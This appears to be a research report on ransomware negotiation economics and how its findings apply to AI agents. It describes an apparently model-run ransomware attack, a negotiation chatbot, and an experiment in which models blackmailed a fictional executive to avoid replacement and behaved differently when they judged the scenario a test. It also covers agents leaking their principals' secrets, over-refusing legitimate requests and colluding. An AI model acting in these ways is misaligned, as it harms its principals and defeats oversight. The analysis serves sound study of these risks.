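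His chats for a hospitality company show how the scheme worked. In the official chat, which his employer and the client could see, Martino pleaded that the company was losing money and offered $1 million. In a private channel, he told the attacker that the insurer was approving only small amounts and to keep refusing until Martino found out the maximum. The attacker then wrote in the official chat that he knew about the insurance. DataBreach.com's *Ransomware negotiator stole at least $10M while selling out his own clients* (2026) adds that Martino had suggested the attacker look for the policy in the stolen files and bring it up, which would have given the client an innocent explanation for how the attacker knew. The company paid $16.48 million.

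This case shows that keeping the maximum from the negotiator and releasing money in steps protects a client only if the maximum doesn't rise when the attacker refuses an offer. Martino didn't know the maximum when he wrote that message, but each refusal gave the client and the insurer a reason to approve more, and he could pass on every new figure.

The information was worth far more than a salary. In the earlier pricing example, knowing the victims' limits gained the attacker an average of $200,000 per victim. Authorities seized more than $10 million in assets from Martino, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. His third of the one successful ransom was about $340,000. Most of the rest presumably came from his clients' payments, though some of the cryptocurrency may have gained value since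 2023. The judge set a restitution hearing for 17 September.

DigitalMint told CyberScoop that it ran background checks and followed industry standards, and that Martino had used channels it couldn't see. Prosecutors haven't accused the company of knowing what he was doing. DigitalMint fired him in April 2025, the day after the Justice Department told it about the investigation and more than a year after the last of the five payments. The official chat would have done little to expose him, because an honest negotiator might have written the same messages.

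This is also a problem for anyone who studies transcripts. A researcher with only the official chat would have recorded a poor victim and a stubborn attacker. The firm, however, could have compared each settlement with the most the client had approved. If Martino's clients kept paying close to their limits while his colleagues' clients settled with BlackCat well below theirs, that would have been a reason to look further, but not proof, because attackers also learn limits from stolen files.

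A negotiator's fee can conflict with the client's interests even when the negotiator commits no crime. Suppose a negotiator earns 5% of the discount. If the attacker opens at $5 million and the client settles at $1 million, the fee is $200,000. If the client refuses to pay, which may be the better choice, the fee is zero. The contract also rewards the negotiator when the attacker opens high. A flat fee removes both problems, but it also removes the reward for negotiating a larger discount. CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months* reports that DigitalMint refused to discuss its fees.

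Three convictions can't show how common disloyalty is. But disloyalty also harms loyal negotiators, because a client can't tell from outside which kind it has hired. In their sentencing memo for Goldberg and Martin, quoted in American Banker, prosecutors wrote that such conduct "erodes" the willingness to hire experts at all.

### What affiliates decide for themselves

LockBit's affiliates seem to have set their own prices. One, known as Swan, agreed on $21,000 with an Austrian municipality and asked a Turkish mining company for about $340,000. He told a Swiss cloud provider that he would look at its finances first, then demanded $2 million. Christopher, the affiliate with the most payments, took relatively small ransoms. Forescout links him to nine payments, and the commissions imply an average of about $31,000.

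Their manners differed too. Christopher stayed cooperative despite a language barrier, while Swan grew impatient when talks stalled. LockBit had tagged only five of the 73 affiliates as "verified". Swan and Christopher were both among the five, so the tag is a poor guide to what a victim could expect.

Victims of ransomware brands nevertheless tended to get smaller discounts in the Dutch cases. Meurs and colleagues suggest that brands hold prices firm to protect their reputation or keep affiliates in line. They infer this from prices and cite no written rule. Affiliates might simply have learned to offer small discounts.

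The size of the discounts could help separate the two explanations. A rule that capped discounts at, say, 50% would leave many settlements at exactly 50% and almost none beyond it, whichever affiliate ran the chat. If affiliates decided for themselves, their averages would differ and the discounts would be more spread out. The 2025 leak has few payments for such a test, but it does show Iofikdis giving a Chinese manufacturer a 60% discount, from $15,000 to $6,000. If LockBit had a strict cap by then, it must have been at least 60%.

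LockBit had other rules, but it enforced them unevenly. Its terms required affiliates to keep the promises they made in the chat before payment. Yet Iofikdis left the manufacturer with a faulty decryptor, and he registered another victim three days after the manufacturer's last, unanswered message.

When an affiliate demanded $50,000 from a Russian state-owned construction company, breaking the ban on Russian targets, a LockBit administrator took over the chat and offered a free decryptor. He said the FBI or a competitor had hacked the affiliate's account. When the decryptor failed, he accused the affiliate of damaging the files on purpose to hurt LockBit's name. LockBit suspended the account. Evidently the operator could discipline affiliates when the harm to itself was serious enough, but did not consider the cheating of a manufacturer in China serious enough.

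The administrator's story may have been an excuse, but the risk he described was real, because anyone with $777 could join the panel and make promises in LockBit's name.

Operators also struggle to collect their own share. In two chats, Forescout found signs that the affiliate had moved the talks off LockBit's platform, and saw no payment reach the known wallets. On a $500,000 ransom, bypassing LockBit would save the affiliate a $100,000 commission and leave the victim with nobody to complain to about the affiliate.

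An affiliate who dislikes a brand's rules can leave for another brand. Artem Stryzhak paid the operators of Nefilim 20% of his ransoms, then worked with Hive from October 2021 (Greig, 2026, *Nefilim, Hive ransomware operator given five-year-plus sentence after guilty plea*). LockBit also charged 20%, as did BlackCat in the case of the three Americans. When brands offer such similar terms, an operator who punishes every broken promise risks losing affiliates to a rival.

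### Who can agree to a deal

Akira's attackers begin by asking whether the person in the chat has the authority to negotiate. This makes sense because a victim's negotiator may need approval from the client's managers and from an insurer, and an offer that either rejects wastes everyone's time. Limited authority also gives a negotiator an advantage, because he can truthfully say that he isn't allowed to pay more. But a negotiator who is allowed to pay more can say the same thing, so the attacker will probably believe it only if the stolen files don't contradict it.

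Attackers use absent superiors in the same way. Iofikdis told the Chinese manufacturer that his boss often took three to five days to respond, and later that the boss hadn't replied. The boss may have existed, since some crews divide the work. CyberMaterial's *Karakurt negotiator sentenced*, for example, describes a Latvian who received eight and a half years in an American prison for negotiating on behalf of Karakurt, a group that mainly steals data. But the manufacturer had already paid and couldn't find out whether anyone above Iofikdis had agreed to the deal.

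If files are encrypted, the victim can ask for a test decryption, which shows that the person in the chat can get a working key. For stolen data, the victim would need to know who else has a copy and whether they accept the deal. Change Healthcare paid BlackCat's operators without the agreement of the affiliate who held the files. A negotiator could at least ask whether the operator, the affiliate and any partners have all agreed, and write the answer into the deal, though nobody could enforce it.

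## Reviewing how automated agents have extorted and bargained so far

As far as anyone can tell, the negotiators in the ransom records were people. Since 2025, some attackers have given part of the work to language models, and researchers have put models in invented situations where making a threat would benefit the model. Most of the evidence so far is about whether agents are willing to make threats. An agent can be willing to threaten without being good at bargaining, and we can't infer much from either trait about how it would respond to a threat.

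### An extorter that didn't keep the key

In late June 2026, an attacker got into a production database server, encrypted part of the data and left a ransom note. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) calls this the first documented ransomware attack that a language model ran from start to finish. Clark directs threat research at Sysdig, a cloud security company, and JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the attacker.

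The best evidence that a model was at work is how quickly it corrected its mistakes. When a login failed, the attacker took 31 seconds to send 15 lines of new code that fixed the cause. The code was also full of plain-language comments, for instance on which databases were most worth destroying. People rarely write comments in commands they'll use once. Clark counted more than 600 separate pieces of code.

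A person was still involved. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* reports that Clark said a human had set up the operation, supplied its servers and chosen the victim. The agent also had a database password that it hadn't found in the victim's systems, so somebody had probably obtained it in an earlier break-in. *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) reports that Aaron Walton of the security company Expel also thinks a person, seemingly unskilled, was directing the model.

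So a human picked the target, and the model worked out how to attack it. Clark hasn't seen the instructions the human gave the model. The human may have told it to demand a ransom and destroy the databases, or the model may have come up with some of that itself. The case shows that a model will carry out extortion, but not that it will do so unasked.

The victim almost certainly could not have recovered its data by paying. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted the originals. It generated the key at random, displayed it once, and neither saved it nor sent it anywhere, so nobody could have unlocked the records unless something else captured that output. The agent then deleted whole databases. It claimed in a code comment that these were backed up on another server, but Clark found no evidence of a backup.

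In the ceiling formula, hP and hN were both 1, so paying for the key was worth nothing. The victim couldn't have known this from the note. If the victim had relied on the Dutch police cases, in which 2.5% of payers never received a key, it would have valued a worthless promise at up to 97.5% of its loss. Asking for a test decryption would have exposed the problem, since the attacker had no means of decrypting the files.

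Nobody has reported a payment, and blockchain records can't show whether anyone made one. The bitcoin address in the note is an example that appears throughout bitcoin's documentation for programmers. It is also a working wallet, which has received about 46 bitcoin over the years and passed on every deposit immediately. Clark can't tell whether the model reproduced the address from its training data or the attacker happens to control it. Scholes treats the attacker as having no bitcoin address, which fits only the first explanation. The note that Clark reproduces also includes no ransom amount, so researchers can't look for a payment of the right size.

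If the model did invent the payment address, a victim who paid would have sent the money to a stranger and received nothing, and the attacker would have earned nothing. Human extorters make mistakes too, but they seldom give victims the wrong payment address.

### The second attempt

The attacker came back in July with a better tool. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes a purpose-built program that locks the encryption key with a second key, whose other half only the attacker should hold. This standard design means that a victim who pays could in principle recover its files. The ransom note has the same contact address as the first one. In it, the attacker promises a key within 48 hours of contact and threatens to delete the key if the victim hasn't made contact after seven days.

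The program mainly seeks out trained AI models and the data used to build them. Clark estimates that recreating these would cost $75,000 to $500,000 per model. The program can't copy data to another machine, and Clark saw no leak site, so the extortion relied on encryption alone. The seven-day deadline is therefore an odd threat, because carrying it out would destroy the only thing the attacker had to sell.

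ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* treats the attacker's repaired key handling as deliberate learning between two attacks about three weeks apart. That seems right, but it is unclear whether a person or a model noticed the mistake. The attacker could also have read about the flaw, because Sysdig published it before the second attack.

The second attack may not have had a victim. Part of Clark's evidence for the first attack is that the model acted on text somebody had planted on the machine where it entered. This suggests that Sysdig was running that machine as a trap, which would also explain how the company captured so much of the attack. The attacker returned to the same machine in July. If it was a trap, nobody lost anything or had a reason to write to the address, so the case can't show how this attacker bargains.

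### How much of an attack the model runs

Most known cases fall somewhere between a person using a chatbot and a fully automated extorter. In August 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that someone had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to extort at least 17 organisations over stolen data. ZeroFox reports that the demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000 and that a human directed the campaign throughout. Demands of that size are ordinary for ransomware. The number of victims is more striking for what may have been one person, though LockBit's busiest affiliate had 14 negotiating victims in about four months.

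*3AM Hits European Schools*, by Baciu of the security company Bitdefender, uses timing to estimate what a human did and what a model did in an attack on British schools. Bitdefender investigated the attack, which was carried out by an affiliate of a brand called 3AM. When a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten everything. Moving on to a new task took minutes. A person would need longer for a complete rewrite than for a small correction, so Baciu thinks a human chose each step and a model handled the retries. Bitdefender never saw the attacker's own machine, so it can't rule out that somebody was copying and pasting between a chat window and the victim's network.

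The finding covers the break-in, and how 3AM's affiliate bargained with the schools, if he did, is a separate matter.

ZeroFox expects inexperienced newcomers to try full automation before established groups do. Established groups depend on victims believing that payment will get them a working key, and a model that mishandles keys could undermine that belief. The reputation condition would predict this pattern. ZeroFox also cites the Sicarii ransomware, in which an error introduced by AI reportedly made recovery impossible even with the attacker's decryptor.

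If ZeroFox is right, the public cases are a poor sample, because careless attackers get caught and written up while capable groups have good reason to keep their tools private. Extortion agents in the known cases lose keys and invent payment addresses, but agents that researchers haven't seen may not. Reports can also overstate the use of agents. ZeroFox traced reports that established brands had "confirmed" AI agents in their operations back to marketing material.

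### Global Group's negotiating chatbot

Global Group, a ransomware brand that appeared in June 2025, advertised AI help with ransom negotiations. Büyükkaya (2025), in *GLOBAL GROUP*, an analysis for the security company EclecticIQ, found that its negotiation site used AI chatbots to help affiliates who spoke no English deal with victims. Two earlier brands had the same administrator, and Büyükkaya thinks Global Group was probably the second under a new name.

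Victims reached a chat page with a countdown timer and could upload a locked file as a test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Group Uses AI Chatbot to Intensify Pressure on Victims* reports Picus Security's finding that the chatbot opened the talks and continued them when no affiliate was available. Affiliates could watch the talks, set deadlines and step in.

It is much less clear whether the software did any bargaining. Axios' *Ransomware gangs experiment with AI* says the chatbots demanded more than $1 million. Büyükkaya reproduces a chat with a demand of $1 million, or about 9.5 bitcoin, and attributes it to an affiliate. The chats Picus read include a demand for exactly 9.5 bitcoin, so the two may well be describing the same conversation. If they are, the only published demand may have come from a human.

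The group also stood to gain from exaggerating. It promoted the chatbot in a recruitment video for affiliates, alongside claims that security software couldn't detect its ransomware and that affiliates would keep 85% of each ransom. LockBit's false boasts about its registration fees are a reason to discount such claims.

Baciu's timing method could help separate the chatbot's messages from the affiliates'. If a 200-word reply arrives as quickly as a five-word one, software probably wrote it. A researcher with the full chats could then compare the discounts that followed human and automated messages. No published work has done this or reported a payment rate or settlement for Global Group. The group had claimed 17 victims by mid-July 2025. ISACA's 2026 article *ai driven ransomware fuels rise in new cyberthreat groups* already calls it defunct. Ransomware brands close for many reasons, so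 this doesn't show that the chatbot failed.

Even a mediocre chatbot could change which victims are worth an attacker's time. Cartwright and colleagues' minimum loss is three times the cost of handling a victim when a = 0.5. If handling one victim costs $3,000 in labor, a loss below $9,000 isn't worth pursuing. If a chatbot cut that cost to $300, the threshold would fall to $900.

### Models that blackmailed a fictional executive

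In all of these cases, a person wanted the extortion to happen. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models would blackmail someone when nobody had asked them to. The models played Alex, an agent that reads and sends email for an invented company. Alex learned from the company's messages that an executive named Kyle was going to shut it down and replace it that afternoon, and that Kyle was having an affair.

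Anthropic ran 16 models from several developers through the scenario 100 times each. In the main version, Alex had instructions to serve American interests, and the replacement model would have the opposite goal. In a second version, Alex had no assigned goal, and according to the emails, its replacement would have the same priorities but perform better. The table gives the blackmail rates for 11 of the 16 models.

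| Model | Conflicting goals and replacement | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

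In a control version with neither a conflict nor a replacement, no model blackmailed Kyle. Having compromising information evidently wasn't enough to make the models threaten people.

In the right-hand column, where replacement no longer put an assigned goal at risk, GPT-4.1 went from 80% to zero and Claude Sonnet 3.7 from 65% to 1%. The assigned goal therefore influenced these two models more than the prospect of being switched off. Self-preservation may partly explain the results for Claude Opus 4 and the Gemini models. The influence of assigned goals should worry anyone who plans to give an agent a firm objective and let it negotiate.

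### How much the blackmail rates mean

The rates can't be used to estimate how often models blackmail people in ordinary use, because Anthropic built the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way out. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive was unreachable, and that Kyle's successor would agree with him. Anthropic also rewrote the prompts repeatedly to make two of its own models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, more likely to misbehave. Collections of published ransom chats have a similar selection problem, but here the researchers selected on purpose and said so. The high blackmail rates among other companies' models are better evidence, since nobody had tuned the prompts for them.

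The models may also have suspected a test. In another 500 trials, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 that it was either in an evaluation or in real use and should first work out which.

- It called the situation real in 21.4% of the trials, and blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of those.
- It called the situation an evaluation in 64.8%, and blackmailed him in 6.5% of those.
- In the remaining 13.8%, it didn't decide.

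Anthropic concludes that its main results might understate how models would behave in real situations. That may be true, but the largest effect came from the notice itself. Even if Opus 4 had blackmailed Kyle in every undecided trial, its overall rate would have been about 30%, compared with at least 86% without the notice. The gap between 55.1% and 6.5% also doesn't prove that the model's belief drove its behaviour, because a model already leaning towards blackmail might be more likely to describe the situation as real. Anthropic warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

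Telling the models not to blackmail people helped only partly. When Anthropic added three rules, including one against using people's private affairs as leverage, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate in the main scenario fell from 96% to 37%.

All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates in the table may not hold for the models that companies are using at the end of 2026. Anthropic wrote at the time that it knew of no real case of a model doing this on its own. JADEPUFFER doesn't clearly count as one, because a person set it up.

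### Willing to threaten, but how skilled?

Anthropic scored whether the model made the threat, not whether Kyle gave in. The experiment therefore didn't measure how skilled the model was at extortion, though its messages give some idea. In the best-known example, Claude Opus 4 told Kyle, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential", and said that otherwise his wife and the board would hear about the affair. Like a ransom note, the message contains a threat, a demand and a promise.

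The threat is weak. Kyle could switch the model off at once, and it then couldn't send the emails unless it had already arranged for them to go out without it. The quoted message mentions no such arrangement. The promise is also weak, because the model would go on reading the company's email and could use the affair again next month. Kyle would be like a company that pays for the deletion of stolen data, with a high hP and no way to check.

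In an earlier demonstration with a simulated desktop, Claude Sonnet 3.6 identified part of this problem, writing in its notes that a threat might backfire and would leave evidence. It then wrote a veiled message that mentioned Kyle's "personal considerations" and gave him seven minutes.

In other runs, the model disclosed the affair without bargaining. Claude Sonnet 3.6 once told Kyle's wife in a message disguised as an automated security alert, and Gemini 2.5 Flash once told the whole company. Neither is extortion, since Kyle had no chance to comply. In both cases the model gave up its leverage and got nothing for it, as a ransomware group would if it published the files before demanding a ransom.

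### How models respond to pressure

The planned replacement, which Anthropic calls a threat to the model, isn't a threat in the sense used for ransom negotiations, because Kyle wants nothing from the model and would go ahead whatever it did. The blackmail scenario therefore isn't evidence of how an agent responds to a demand.

In a companion scenario slightly closer to this report's subject, a message that claimed to be from a rival company asked Alex for confidential blueprints. The rival appeared to share Alex's assigned goal, but Alex had no specific evidence that the message was genuine, and its own job was safe. Claude Sonnet 3.6 and both Gemini 2.5 models leaked the documents in all 100 trials, GPT-4.1 in 99, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in four. Without the conflict of goals, only one trial of one model ended in a leak.

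Nobody threatened the model, so this experiment is evidence about gullibility rather than resistance to coercion. But a model that hands over blueprints because of one email might also believe an attacker who falsely claims to have stolen its principal's data. The experiment doesn't test that, and a model might be more suspicious of an enemy than of an apparent ally.

### No record of agents extorting agents

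Nobody seems to have published an archive of extortion between automated agents. In every case above, the target was a person, real or invented, or an organisation that people run. Global Group's victims may have used AI to draft their replies, but nobody could tell from the chat.

Researchers could start to build such a record with the code Anthropic released for its experiments. They could have a second model play Kyle, or act for him, and let the two models continue until one gives in or carries out its threat. This would be as artificial as the original scenario, but it would measure whether threats work, which the original didn't. It could also include a version in which the extorter is bluffing and has no evidence of the affair.

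Such a record could also include the agents' instructions, which are text that a researcher can save with the conversation. Ransom chats almost never include the instructions behind the messages. Without them, Hack and Wu could only guess what the victims in their chats would have paid, and Clark couldn't tell whether the payment address came from the attacker or the model. If an agent's instructions let it pay up to $300,000 and it settles at $290,000, the researcher knows that it settled $10,000 below its limit.

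## Deciding which findings carry over to automated agents

No archive of real extortion between agents exists, but *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment on agents pressuring each other. It analysed more than 52,000 conversations in which one language model tried to get something from another, usually under instructions to persuade, deceive or coerce it. The stakes were invented, and nobody paid a ransom. The detailed evidence on prices, broken promises and what happens after a refusal is still about people. Anyone planning for automated extortion therefore has to argue by analogy, and it is safer to judge each finding separately.

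### A procedure for one finding

1. State the finding and the cases it comes from.
2. Name the mechanism behind it, in terms of what each side knows, wants and can do.
3. Ask whether the mechanism still works when software acts for the extorter, the target or both.
4. Grade the transfer. It is strong if automation leaves the mechanism intact, conditional if the mechanism survives only under some designs or in some markets, and weak if it needs something that software lacks.

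Many analogies fail at the second step because the mechanism behind the finding is unknown. Longer ransom chats end in payment more often, but nobody knows whether the talking persuades victims or whether paying just takes more messages. Without knowing the mechanism, we can't tell whether it would apply to automated agents, so the finding shouldn't transfer. LockBit's slow replies do have a known cause, time zones, but time zones wouldn't delay software.

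The grade applies to the mechanism, not the numbers. For example, 2.5% of Dutch payers never received a key, but that figure is not evidence of how often an agent would withhold one.

| Finding | Mechanism | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Price follows information about the target | An extorter who knows a target's limit can ask for it | Strong |
| Refusal shifts attacks as well as deterring them | Extorters move to whatever still pays | Conditional |
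| Delegates leak or misuse their principal's position | The delegate knows things the other side would pay for, and the principal can't watch everything it does | Conditional |
| Reputation needs a lasting identity | Cheating costs future income only if the record follows the cheater | Strong |
| Testable promises sell better than untestable ones | Buyers mark down what they can't check | Conditional |

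### Price and information

Knowing the most a target will pay is worth as much to a program as to a person, because the gain comes from asking the right price. Automation mostly makes that limit cheaper to find. Human attackers can steal a company's financial records and still misread them. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) had language models search half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the failed energy company. Without human help, a model found material that could be used for blackmail, including an executive's affair. Processing the whole archive with a cheap model cost $60 to $100, or less than 70 cents per employee.

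The best objection to carrying these findings over is that agents may not use information in bargaining the way people do. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 9,840 supply contract negotiations between language models, in which the buyer knew the demand for the product and the seller didn't. Instructions about how patient to be had the most influence on how the two sides split the gains, accounting for 90% of the explained variation. It seems that the price can depend more on the agents' prompts than on the facts.

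But the agent's prompt is also information about the target. A company that loses $50,000 a day can tell its agent to bargain as if delay cost nothing, but this helps only while the extorter doesn't know about the instruction. The prompt is therefore one more thing for an extorter to find out, and the finding's grade stays strong.

But a different design could break the link. Zhang and colleagues built an automated procedure in which each side enters its limit in encrypted form and the software returns either a ransom amount or no deal, without showing either limit to the other side. An extorter who has already read the target's insurance policy would have little reason to use it, so it mainly protects targets whose limits are still secret.

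### Cheap haggling and smaller targets

Suppose haggling earns the extorter 5% of the target's value more than naming a fixed price would. A negotiation that costs $5,000 in labour is then profitable only if the target is worth more than $100,000, but if software can do it for $50, the threshold falls to $1,000.

Carlini and colleagues describe this as the end of a trade-off. An attack is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing it. Attackers used to choose between putting a lot of work into one rich target and sending the same crude demand to everyone, because tailoring demands to thousands of victims took too much labour. A model can do the tailoring without being very reliable. If it bungles one case in ten, the attacker loses about a tenth of the income.

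*Ransomware 3.0* (2025), which describes a research prototype, estimates that the model costs about $0.70 for a complete run and predicts that smaller victims will become profitable. But access to a victim's network still cost $439 on average in early 2026. If one victim in five pays, the average payment must be about $2,200 just to cover access, even if bargaining is free. For now, the price of access probably limits how small a target can profitably be, but that price has been falling.

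This weakens refusal as a deterrent. If an attack costs $500 in total and the average payment is $10,000, attackers make money as long as more than one victim in twenty pays. In some mass data thefts, fewer victims than that have paid, but victims of encryption have generally paid more often. The other half of the finding, that refusal pushes attackers towards different targets and methods, should carry over well because software can switch targets faster than a gang can.

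Both halves carry over only if the agent or its owner keeps track of income. The ransom note in the first JADEPUFFER attack may have contained a payment address that the attacker didn't control. An agent like that could keep attacking whether or not anyone paid, unless its owner noticed and stopped it.

### Delegates that leak without a motive

Angelo Martino gave BlackCat his clients' positions because BlackCat paid him. This finding carries over to automated agents because an attacker could pay the company that runs the agent, or its employees, even though the agent has no bank account. A principal that hires a negotiating agent on someone else's servers still has to trust people it can't watch. It would be safer if it kept a complete log of what the agent sent and to whom, which Martino's clients could not have done for his private channel.

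Agents also reveal secrets without getting anything in return. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models that acted for one party while talking to another. In one of its illustrations, a car seller tells the agent to ask for $15,000, accept no less than $12,000 and keep that minimum secret. When the buyer asks for the lowest price, the agent answers that the seller would go as low as $12,000. It then agrees to $11,500 and adds that the seller seems motivated.

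Nine of the 13 models harmed their principal in fewer than 20% of the tests. On 24 scenarios that Li and Shi wrote later, these nine models leaked a secret in 18% of conversations and the principal's private limit in 9%. Three other models almost never leaked but often refused their principal's legitimate requests, 82% of the time in the later scenarios. Better prompts and extra training reduced one fault but worsened the other. In a ransom negotiation, an agent that refuses too often might not pass on an offer that its principal had approved.

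Instructions to keep secrets help less than one would hope. In *MAGPIE* (2025), telling agents which facts were private, rather than leaving them to work it out, lowered the leak rate by only 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In failures that *Loyal Agents* (2026) examined, the agent gave away a fact that nobody had asked for while making a legitimate request. A ransom negotiator makes the same mistake by writing that the insurer has approved only small amounts, which reveals to the attacker that there is an insurer.

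People betray their principals for money, while agents seem to leak because their training makes them helpful to whoever is talking to them, and better training may fix that. By the procedure above, paid betrayal therefore carries over only where somebody behind the agent can profit from it. Leaking by agents is a separate finding, and the human cases add little to it beyond an idea of what a leaked limit is worth.

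### What one copy gives away about the rest

One company's ransom payment gives the extorter only a little information about the next company, but an agent's payment is evidence about every agent that runs the same model with similar instructions.

Suppose an attack costs $50,000 and a target that gives in pays $75,000. If 1,000 human victims each have a 50% chance of paying, an attack brings in $37,500 on average, so nobody attacks. If the targets are instead 1,000 copies of one agent, the extorter might think there is a 50% chance that all of them would pay and a 50% chance that none would. The first attack still loses $12,500 on average. But if the first copy pays, the extorter can expect to gain $25,000 from each of the other 999, and if it refuses, the extorter can stop, so the plan is worth about $12.5 million on average. Extortion is profitable only against the copies, even though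 the average willingness to pay is the same in both cases.

Refusals are just as informative, which helps with the collective-action problem that defeats human victims. If one agent design negotiates for all 250 vulnerable organisations in the earlier example, its designer can have it refuse for all of them. That costs $50 million in the first round and saves $150 million in every later one, provided attackers notice and give up. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a related argument from decision theory, that an agent facing others very similar to itself should expect them to choose as it does.

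An extorter can also rehearse against a copy of its target. The theory of programs that read each other usually assumes that both sides can do so and that it costs nothing. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) drops both assumptions, which fits extortion better. An extorter can rent the model its target uses and practise on it, but the target doesn't know which extorter to practise against. If a company's agent remembers nothing between conversations and reveals the most it will pay in 9% of them, an extorter who can open 20 conversations has about an 85% chance of learning that amount.

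Real copies of a model differ in their instructions and principals, and their replies vary at random. *Loyal Agents* shows the same model in the same scenario leaking in one run and not in another. One copy's concession is therefore strong evidence of what the other copies will do, but not proof.

### Reputation when names are cheap

An extorter keeps a promise if breaking it would lose more later than it gains now. This also holds for software, which can change its name more easily than a ransomware gang can. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either work honestly or cheat once, drop its identity and start again with a worse one. A good reputation brings in business, so an agent that has one can steal more by cheating but also has more to lose. BlackCat's operators faced the same temptation when they disappeared with a $22 million payment.

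In the earlier example, an extorter gained $100,000 by cheating and lost $20,000 a period until victims trusted his new name. If victims trust an agent's new identity as much as its old one after a single period, the loss is worth only $18,000 at a discount factor of 0.9. The agent would then need to leave a deposit of more than $82,000, forfeited if it cheats, to keep it honest. Gatta and colleagues warn that deposits also make honest work more expensive, so an agent may put less effort into it.

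One market of this kind already exists. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain and collecting ratings of them, and its registries have been live on Ethereum since January 2026. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), most registered identities are placeholders, and a single rating is enough to fake a reputation, at a cost of $0.0027 to $0.055 depending on the blockchain. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements in which removing suspicious reviewers left between 15.8% and 86.8% of rated agents with no ratings.

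The strongest objection is that agents need not have disposable names. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving every agent a unique identifier, which would make its record harder to escape than a gang's. But this supports the finding that reputation needs a lasting identity, because the identifier would provide one. It would also have to point to whoever controls the agent, since otherwise the controller could start another agent.

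Cheap names raise hP and so lower what a target should be willing to pay, but they don't protect it from the threat itself.

### Commitments that others can read

Human victims have reason to pay more for a decryption key, which they can test, than for a promise to delete stolen data, which they can't verify. Agents may not make that distinction. In one scenario that Smith and colleagues ran, an agent submitted code with a security flaw and a second agent decided whether to approve it. In most approvals that involved no provable falsehood, the reviewer relied partly on claims that the first agent had no way of knowing were true, and repeated them as fact. Across the three scenarios with a reviewer, instructions to deceive raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points. An agent this trusting might pay as readily for a promise of deletion as for a key, so the finding carries over only to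 agents that give less weight to claims they can't check.

Automation could also make more promises checkable. A person can't reliably forget what they have read, but a program can erase a file, and someone might be able to confirm from its code that it will. Hammond and colleagues argue that the ability to make credible commitments is "dual-use" because it lets parties who don't trust each other make deals that benefit both, but also makes extortion more effective. One of their examples is a ransomware attacker who can credibly commit to restoring the data after payment.

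For the victim in the earlier examples, a perfectly reliable promise lowers hP from 0.3 to 0, which by the ceiling formula raises the ceiling from $500,000 to $800,000. If the attacker charges the full ceiling, the victim expects to lose $800,000 with or without the reliable promise, so the attacker gets the whole gain. If a quarter of victims pay, income per attack rises from $125,000 to $200,000, which would attract more attackers.

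The ability to make verifiable commitments would also help a target that wants to refuse. A hospital can break a pledge never to pay, but an agent that verifiably can't pay has to refuse, and the hospital bears the consequences. Hammond and colleagues point out that some commitments are believable only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to remove human control. They give the warning example of Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership were incapacitated.

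Game theorists have worked out what programs could do if they read each other's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a program that defects unless it finds a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit this program. Two copies of it cooperate if the permitted length is large enough, even though each must first find a proof about the other. A target's agent could use the same idea and pay only if it finds a proof that the extorter's program will release the key.

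In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) extend this to programs that see only part of each other. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. They treat that as a danger because the cooperating programs may be colluding against the people they work for. An extorter's agent and a target's agent that could read each other might agree on a deal that suits them both but costs the target more, much as Martino and BlackCat did.

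Agents that can commit also have a reason to do it early. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents that care only about consequences give in to credible threats and make threats whenever they expect them to work, so whoever commits first controls the other. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) similarly argues that when irrevocable commitments can depend on what others have committed to, the first agent to commit can extract favours if it has a suitable threat.

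Commitments are dangerous when both sides make them before learning of each other's. Suppose an extorter's agent has bound itself never to accept less than $500,000, and a target's agent never to pay more than $300,000. Two people would probably settle somewhere in between, but these agents can't, and the files are lost. Kokotajlo's post gives a larger-scale example, in which two AI systems commit to punishing bullies, disagree slightly about what counts as bullying and end up at war. He presents his claims as strong but weakly held, and no experiment has yet shown such a race between capable agents.

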